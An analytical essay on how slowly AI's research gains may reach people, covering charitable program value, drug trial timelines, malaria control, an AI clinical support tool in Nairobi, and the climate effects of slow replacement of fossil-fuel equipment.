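A donor who pays for an irrigation canal today expects it to help people for decades. If AI ended poverty sooner, the canal's later benefits would be worth little. A program that gives the same benefit every year for 20 years keeps a quarter of its value if AI ends the need after 5 years, three-quarters if the need ends after 15 years, and all of it if the need lasts beyond 20 years.

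Nobody knows the date, so the donor has to weight these cases by their probabilities:

$$\text{Share of value kept} = \sum_i p_i \, \frac{\min(T_i,\, 20)}{20}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the need ends in year $T_i$. The weights below are examples, not forecasts.

| View of the lag | Need ends in year 5 | Need ends in year 15 | Need lasts beyond year 20 | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
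| Short | 50% | 30% | 20% | 55% |
| Middle | 20% | 30% | 50% | 78% |
| Long | 5% | 15% | 80% | 93% |

Even someone who sees a 50% chance that AI will end the need within five years should expect the program to keep more than half of its value. The loss could still change which program to fund. A cash payment that a family spends this year keeps all of its value in every row. To be the better choice, the canal would have to do about 1.8 times as much good per dollar as the cash, before allowing for AI, under the short view and 1.1 times as much under the long view.

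The loss also depends on when the benefits arrive. Many donors already give later benefits less weight. If they discount them by 5% a year, the early years make up more of the total, so the program keeps 35% of its value when the need ends in year 5 and 83% when it ends in year 15. Schooling for young children loses more because its benefits come later, once the children are working. If those benefits arrive in years 11 to 30, schooling loses all its value when the need ends in year 5 and keeps only a quarter when it ends in year 15.

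A program's value depends on how long the people it serves need it, which could be until long after output surges in the United States or China. If abundance arrived in those countries in year 5 but took another ten years to reach rural Niger, an irrigation canal in Niger would keep three-quarters of its value instead of one-quarter. Cash transfers paid for by AI wealth could arrive sooner than robots, but they would reduce the canal's value less, because a family that cash had lifted to $3.00 a day would still want water for its crops.

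## Disease when laboratory and clinic work stays slow

AI can speed up the discovery of a drug far more than its testing, manufacture and delivery, so a research boom may be slow to reach patients, even though a cure can help a family whose income never rises. Cheap remedies already exist for some of the diseases that kill the most people in poor countries.

### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known optimistic forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that AI would compress the next 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years. That period would begin once AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and a company can run millions of copies of it. By the end of it, Amodei expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases. He thinks cancer deaths could fall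 by 95% or more and that people might live twice as long.

Amodei claims that a few broad tools, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Researchers make about one such discovery a year, and he thinks they could make ten if many more of them were brilliant. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.

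The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because part of the delay was a wait for data. Researchers learned what CRISPR does in bacteria by matching its sequences to viral DNA, which first had to be sequenced. Better thinkers would probably have worked this out sooner, but perhaps not 20 years sooner.

Amodei himself lists such limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Sometimes the necessary data doesn't exist. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits slow the use of new technology, and physics limits what is possible. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. But the limits make him very skeptical that a century of progress could happen in a single year.

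He also stresses that AI would go beyond analyzing data to run whole research projects, directing robots or human assistants at the bench. This matters because few of a medical scientist's most important tasks require only reasoning. Other observers accept the forecast's direction but not necessarily its size. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) describes the group as "cautiously ambivalent" about how large the change will be.

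### What instant discovery would change

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, 4 for discovery and 8 for testing and approval. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take 8 years.

Other improvements would have different effects. The table assumes that 100 drugs enter testing each year and that 10% succeed, which is roughly today's success rate according to Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026).

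| What changes | Years from start to approval | Drugs approved each year | Drugs in testing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 10 | 800 |
| Instant discovery | 8 | 10 | 800 |
| Instant discovery, ten times as many candidates | 8 | 100 | 8,000 |
| Instant discovery, 50% success rate | 8 | 50 | 800 |
| Instant discovery, testing twice as fast | 4 | 10 | 400 |
| All of these | 4 | 500 | 4,000 |

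The last column is too high in every row, because companies drop many failed drugs early, but the proportions are still useful.

More candidates and a higher success rate produce many more drugs, but the first still takes eight years. They do make it more likely that a particular disease has a treatment by then. A company that tests one candidate with a 10% chance of success will probably have no drug after eight years. If companies test ten such candidates at once, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If each candidate has a 50% chance, that rises to 99.9%.

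Testing ten times as many drug candidates would require roughly ten times as many volunteers, doctors and trial sites. Amodei raised a similar worry in a February 2026 interview with Patel, that AI would find drugs faster than the approval process could handle them.

Faster testing does the most to get the first new drugs to patients sooner. If testing takes eight years, only drugs discovered in the first two years of Amodei's ten-year schedule would reach patients within the decade, and none would arrive in time on his five-year schedule. Biologists could then make a century of discoveries on schedule while patients saw few of the benefits until later. If testing takes one year, patients could get drugs discovered in any of the first nine years of the decade.

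### How short a trial can be

Amodei thinks a drug could get through the process in about a year. In his view, trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to tell a small benefit from chance. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He thinks they could have done it in about two months.

The statistics support him on the size of trials. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

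$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual threshold for significance. A drug with a $d$ of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while one with a $d$ of 0.8 needs only 25. A hospital can recruit 50 people much faster than 800.

Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and cheaper, objects that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat whose bone loss closely resembles that of women after menopause. Partly for that reason, 83.7% of drugs in the final stage of osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development.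 Fractures are fairly rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically has to follow 10,000–16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

Even here, a trial could show the benefit of a nearly perfect drug within a year. Suppose 2% of patients on the existing treatment break a bone each year, and a new drug prevents every fracture. In a one-year trial with 500 people in each group, researchers would expect about ten fractures on the existing treatment and none on the new drug. Amodei's argument therefore covers more diseases than Teslo allows, but it requires drugs far better than almost any that exist. A one-year trial also can't detect harm that appears in the fifth year.

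Aging is harder still, because researchers would have to follow many people for decades to show that a drug extends life, unless they had an early sign that reliably predicted the result. Amodei agrees that aging research needs such a sign. Regulators already accept some early signs, known as *surrogate endpoints*, such as a change in a blood test that predicts survival.

Surrogate endpoints also influence which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumors. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. If AI improved drug design while trials stayed slow, companies would have good reason to concentrate on diseases where trials give results quickly, and research on diseases that need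 longer trials could fall further behind.

AI could help identify new surrogate endpoints by searching old trial records. But researchers spent 12 years getting bone density accepted as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow official process more than scientific difficulty. She also points out that AI needs human data to predict how drugs will behave in people, and that most of this data has to come from trials. Slow early trials would therefore hold back drug design too.

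Policy causes some of the delay. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the researchers notify the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that trial sites there start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as sites in the United States. Other governments could copy the Australian system without help from AI.

A one-year path therefore looks plausible for vaccines and for drugs that cure an infection within weeks, but much less so for Alzheimer's or heart disease, where patients may need years of treatment before anyone knows whether it worked.

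### The timetable for rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In an earlier trial, patients on the most effective dose could force 98.4 milliliters more air out of their lungs after 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo could force out 20.3 milliliters less, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*.

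In July 2026, Insilico announced the start of Phase 3, the final stage of testing before approval. The first patient took the drug on September 9. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would put it in 2029 or 2030.

About 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. That leaves two to three years for finding patients, analyzing the results and getting approval. AI could help with all of this, for example by searching medical records for suitable patients or drafting the application. But even if everything else were instant, the treatment would still take a year.

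Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they're right, AI could improve enormously before anyone learns whether rentosertib works in a large trial. The newer AI might design a better drug for the same disease, but its testing would have to start from the beginning.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

AI already speeds up the earliest part of research. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that took hours to do reading, hypothesis work and data interpretation that would typically take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. But if these tasks take three months of a three-year project, making them instant shortens the project by only 8%.

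*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, concludes that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking, as earlier work gets easier.

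The scientists estimated for themselves how much time AI saved them, and people have previously misjudged this. A longer backlog could contain many excellent ideas, or it could have grown because AI made mediocre ones easy to write down. If most are mediocre, scientists could waste scarce laboratory time on them unless AI also helps them choose.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Automated laboratories could do some of the testing around the clock, but they have to be built first. They would help most with experiments on cells and chemicals, and much less with trials in which patients must take a drug for a year.

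### Malaria and the remedies that already exist

Stopping Alzheimer's disease still requires a discovery, because nobody knows how to do it. But doctors can usually cure malaria with cheap drugs if they catch it early, and families can prevent many infections by sleeping under treated nets. Yet malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, out of 282 million cases, according to Global Issues' *Drug resistance and underfunding threaten progress towards eliminating killer disease* (2025). Africa had 95% of the deaths.

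Existing tools already save more people than malaria kills. The World Health Organization's *World Malaria Report 2025* estimates that malaria programs and other improvements, such as rising living standards, prevented 1 million deaths in 2024 and 14 million since 2000.

Coverage varies widely among the tools:

- **Nets:** Newer types, which work better against mosquitoes that resist older insecticides, made up 84% of the nets that programs distributed in Africa in 2024, up from 10% in 2019, according to People Daily (2026).
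- **Preventive medicine:** Health workers gave seasonal malaria drugs to 54 million children.
- **Vaccines:** WHO recommended the first malaria vaccine in 2021. By 2026, 25 countries were introducing vaccines to protect 10 million children a year, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026).

The new nets spread quickly because programs already handing out nets switched to them. The vaccines require trained staff, refrigeration and several visits for each child. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 40 million births a year, so 10 million children is about a quarter of one year's births, though some of the other children live where malaria is rare.

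Africa is off track for its malaria targets because of climate change, growing resistance to drugs and insecticides, falling donations and inadequate coverage, according to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026). The Global Fund, which pays for much of the world's malaria control, calls the 2025 cuts in international health funding "abrupt and far-reaching" in its *Results Report 2026* (2026). A laboratory discovery wouldn't restore that money, though taxes or gifts from AI wealth could.

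Progress can also be quick without a new discovery. Burkina Faso reported 32% fewer malaria cases in 2025 than in 2024, and reported deaths fell from about 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The article comes from Malaria Consortium, a charity that works there and has an interest in good news. Although reported deaths miss people who die at home, and one year's fall may partly reflect the weather, a drop of that size in one year would be remarkable for any new drug.

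Research still matters for malaria, because resistance could make today's drugs useless and a better product can be much easier to deliver. Amodei mentions single-dose vaccines and genetic changes that could spread through wild mosquitoes and wipe them out. Either could do more than years of work on supply chains. But at the 2024 rate, malaria would kill about 3 million people in five years, and a perfect vaccine designed by AI today would save none of them if testing took eight years. This is one reason ordinary health programs keep much of their value even if the lag is short.

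Amodei guessed in 2024 that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5–10 years. He argued that people generally use new medicines when they become available, unlike some other technologies. That is truer where patients have clinics nearby and someone to pay. In 2026, he told Patel that polio was the hardest case, since health workers are still trying to eradicate it decades after the vaccine arrived. He said he worried more about the developing world, where markets often fail to deliver even older technology.

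### AI in a Nairobi clinic

AI can also help clinics make better use of the medicines they already have. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI model. It checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, but the clinician makes the decisions.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Penda Health and OpenAI, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some with clinicians who had the AI Consult tool and some with clinicians who didn't. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At Penda alone, using the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

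These are large benefits for a tool that needed no new drug or equipment. The results probably overstate the improvement in care somewhat, because the doctors judged written records, and a tool that gets clinicians to write fuller notes can make the same care look better. OpenAI also helped evaluate its own product. The researchers found no clear difference in how many patients said they felt better afterward, but most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a useful tool might not raise that number much.

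Software like this could spread much faster than a new drug, and a newer model might catch more mistakes. But the tool worked well only after Penda encouraged its staff to use it, and Penda's clinics already had computers and electronic records. Many rural clinics have neither. Even with perfect advice, a nurse who suspects malaria needs a test kit and the right tablets.

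## Climate change when power plants and factories are replaced slowly

A clean power plant built ten years late only stops new emissions. The carbon dioxide (CO2) emitted during the delay stays in the air and keeps warming the planet for centuries. By contrast, a malaria vaccine that arrives ten years late protects everyone from then on, though it can't bring back the people who died waiting.

Warming from CO2 depends roughly on the total amount people have ever emitted, regardless of when they emitted it. Scientists can therefore estimate a *carbon budget*, the amount people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. Emissions during each year of the lag use up some of that budget, even if AI has already designed the technology that would end them.

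### What remains of the carbon budget

People will emit about 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Deforestation and other land-use changes add 5.1 billion tonnes, for a total of 43.3 billion, up from 42.8 billion in 2025.

The fall in fossil emissions may not last. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes it largely to the conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which reduced oil use. The estimate is also uncertain, and emissions may have risen by up to 0.6%.

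The table gives the remaining budgets from CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency.

| Warming limit | CO2 left to emit (billion tonnes) | Years left at 2026 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | Less than 4 |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 12 |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 24 |

Keeping emissions within the 1.5°C figure would give only an even chance of staying below the limit, and other estimates of the budget are lower. IGCC, a yearly update of climate indicators, put the remaining budget at 130 billion tonnes at the start of 2026.

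The carbon budgets for 1.5°C and 2°C differ by 885 billion tonnes of CO2, so about 177 billion tonnes cause a tenth of a degree of warming. A ten-year lag at today's emissions would add about a quarter of a degree. This conversion is rough because the budgets also depend on assumptions about methane and other gases.

The world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to a scenario from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy use. The agency still considers it possible to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after it reaches 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades (Evans, 2026, *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*).

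### Replacing equipment that lasts 30 years

Suppose AI delivers a clean technology in 2028 that is cheaper than any fossil alternative for power plants, factories and vehicles. Owners switch to it only when their old equipment reaches the end of a 30-year life. If the equipment's ages are evenly spread, they replace one-thirtieth (about 3%) of today's stock each year. The table compares this with replacement three times as fast.

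| Year | Share still burning fossil fuel, normal replacement | Share still burning fossil fuel, three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100% | 100% |
| 2035 | 77% | 30% |
| 2045 | 43% | 0% |
| 2058 | 0% | 0% |

If the whole stock now emits 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, replacing it at the normal rate would result in another 573 billion tonnes after 2028, more than the remaining budget for 1.7°C. Replacing it three times as fast would result in 191 billion tonnes, more than the remaining budget for 1.5°C. The extra emissions from normal replacement would cause about 0.2°C of warming.

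That difference, 382 billion tonnes, equals exactly ten years of today's fossil emissions. Tripling the speed of replacement would therefore prevent as many emissions as inventing the technology ten years sooner. In this example, each year that AI brings the invention forward still saves a full year of emissions at either speed of replacement. But if the technology already exists, more intelligence helps only by getting people to build it faster or by making it cheap enough that owners replace their plants sooner.

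If AI made clean electricity much cheaper, scrapping coal plants early could become profitable, but a modest improvement would leave the 30-year schedule unchanged. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, of which $40 pays for fuel and upkeep. A clean plant that produces electricity for $60 would be the cheaper replacement when an old coal plant closes. But the owner of a working coal plant has already paid to build it, so replacing it early saves money only once clean electricity costs less than $40.

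The example assumes a 30-year life, but most cars wear out sooner, and many steel mills and cement works last longer. It also leaves out growth in demand, so even the normal schedule looks easier than it would be. CSIRO expects growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles to avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes more CO2 in 2026 than in 2025. This would offset only two-thirds of the emissions growth from rising energy demand, so demand alone would add about 0.75 billion tonnes.

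To follow the 30-year schedule, clean technology would have to offset all of that growth and also cut today's emissions by one-thirtieth, or 1.27 billion tonnes, every year. Together, these come to about 2 billion tonnes a year, four times what solar, wind and electric vehicles are adding now. The faster schedule would require about nine times what they are adding now. Waits for permits, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines would slow the replacement further, and IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists several of these as already delaying data centers.

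Electricity has decarbonized further than the rest of the energy system. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* that clean sources of electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. Emissions from power generation fell 0.9%, but total emissions from fossil fuels and industry still rose 0.7%. Cheap clean technology has clearly helped, but so far mostly by meeting new demand.

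### Taking the carbon back out

A late solution could undo some of the damage if it included machines that remove CO2 from the air. Such machines exist, but according to Global Carbon Budget, all newer removal methods, which exclude planting forests, offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions each year, or at most about 2.2 million tonnes of CO2.

Removing the extra 382 billion tonnes of emissions caused by slow replacement would take 30 years at almost 13 billion tonnes a year, nearly 6,000 times what machines remove today. Trees already remove far more than machines do, but new and regrown forests offset only about half of the emissions from permanent deforestation.

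AI could find much better ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and an economy full of capable robots might build the equipment quickly. This is the best reason to think that a lag followed by an industrial explosion would do less lasting harm to the climate. But large-scale removal would need a huge amount of equipment and energy, so it couldn't start during the lag. It also couldn't reverse deaths from heat waves or the extinction of species.

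### AI's electricity use

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours given in IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects data centers to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Their emissions would reach about 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, or a little under 1% of today's fossil emissions.

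The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But people now ask AI to do much more, and generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The IEA's forecast is therefore uncertain, especially after 2030, when the agency thinks growth could exceed its central projection.

*Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint* is more pessimistic. In its baseline, AI-related emissions grow 16.6-fold between 2024 and 2050 because demand for computing outpaces gains in efficiency. Based on the IEA's figures, all data centers together now emit roughly 175 million tonnes a year. Even if that whole amount grew 16.6-fold, it would reach about 2.9 billion tonnes, or 8% of today's fossil emissions. This would be a serious addition, but much smaller than the emissions from existing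 power plants, factories and vehicles.

Emissions from this electricity use could grow even if ordinary businesses don't adopt AI widely, because a company can fill a data center with AI systems that do research. But if better software alone drove the explosion in AI capability and the number of chips stayed fixed, electricity use might hardly change.

### Savings that depend on adoption

AI can also reduce emissions, for example by finding methane leaks or helping grid operators use more wind power. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) cites an IEA estimate that broad use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by about 5% of the energy-related total in 2035. If that total is near today's level, the cut would be about 1.9 billion tonnes, more than five times the expected emissions from data centers.

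The IEA later estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the energy that final users consume. Both estimates assume wide deployment, and the later one applies only if energy users overcome the barriers to it. Energy companies told the agency that their biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills. If adoption reached less than about a fifth of the 5% potential, the savings wouldn't offset the emissions from data centers.

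Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Green and intelligent*, they estimate that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in just three sectors, while data centers would add 0.4–1.6 billion. Their figures include gases other than CO2, converted to the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.

| Sector | What AI is supposed to do | Cut in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
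|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Get up to 20% more output from solar and wind through better grid management | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make substitutes tastier, and in the higher estimate as cheap as the real thing | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Increase ride sharing and make electric vehicles cheaper | 0.5–0.6 |

To get these numbers, Stern and colleagues rated each technology on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility. They then used the past adoption of similar technologies to turn those ratings into market shares, with and without help from AI. The numbers therefore assume wide deployment. In the highest estimate, substitutes make up 27–50% of the meat and dairy market by 2035, compared with 8–14% without AI. For that to happen, companies would have to build many food factories in under ten years, and people would have to change what they eat.

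The electricity estimate seems better suited to a lopsided takeoff, since a grid operator can install forecasting software without replacing any plants. But software can't increase the wind or sunlight available. For better management to raise output by 20% only by using electricity that now goes to waste, solar and wind farms would have to be wasting a sixth of what they could produce, and grids that waste less than that would gain less.

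Stern and colleagues also leave out *rebound effects*, in which people respond to a saving by consuming more. If AI makes driving cheaper, for instance, people may drive farther. But their estimate also excludes most of the economy, where AI might cut emissions further. It is useful for showing what successful adoption could achieve, but it isn't a forecast of what would happen if adoption is slow.

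Evidence on what AI has done so far is weaker. *The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap* compares the spread of AI with progress on the United Nations' development goals. It finds a fairly consistent link for clean energy and education, but a weaker and less stable one for climate action. These correlations don't establish what AI caused, but they fit the idea that software alone replaces few furnaces.

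### Slow building, fossil growth and clean growth

The effect on the climate depends on how quickly people build and which energy they use. The table starts from today's fossil emissions and covers the 30 years from 2028, using illustrative assumptions.

| World | Assumption | Fossil CO2 (billion tonnes) | Added warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research boom with slow building | Owners replace one-thirtieth of the stock each year with clean equipment | about 570 | 0.3°C |
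| Industrial expansion on fossil energy | Emissions double within five years, then stay level | about 2,200 | 1.2°C |
| Industrial expansion on clean energy | Owners replace the whole stock within ten years | about 190 | 0.1°C |

The scenario in which AI research booms but construction stays slow has the most evidence behind it because it is closest to the present. Emissions would fall slowly even if AI designed an ideal power plant tomorrow, because new plants would still take a long time to build. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035, largely because the growth would be concentrated in rich countries and in services that use little energy.

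That estimate is of little use for an industrial expansion, in which growth would come from mines, steel and robots. The decade from 2000 to 2010 is a better guide to an expansion on fossil energy. China industrialized very quickly, mostly with coal, and world fossil emissions rose from about 25 billion tonnes a year to more than 33 billion. AI companies have also shown that they will use fossil fuel when they are in a hurry. The IEA expects gas plants built at data centers to supply 15–27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. But orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers can't keep up, so a fossil expansion would also face bottlenecks.

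China now offers some of the best evidence that an economy could expand on clean energy. It accounts for half of the emissions that renewable power and electric vehicles avoid worldwide, and Global Carbon Budget projects that its fossil emissions will fall 0.9% in 2026. CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew while significantly cutting their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the decade before. But none of those economies was close to doubling every few years, so their record is weak evidence that an industrial explosion would be clean.

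Building clean power quickly wouldn't automatically close the old plants. Robot factories would use enormous amounts of electricity, and a coal plant would stay profitable as long as electricity sold for more than the cost of its fuel and upkeep. The old plants would close only if clean power became cheap enough to undercut that cost, or if governments taxed the emissions or ordered the plants to shut.
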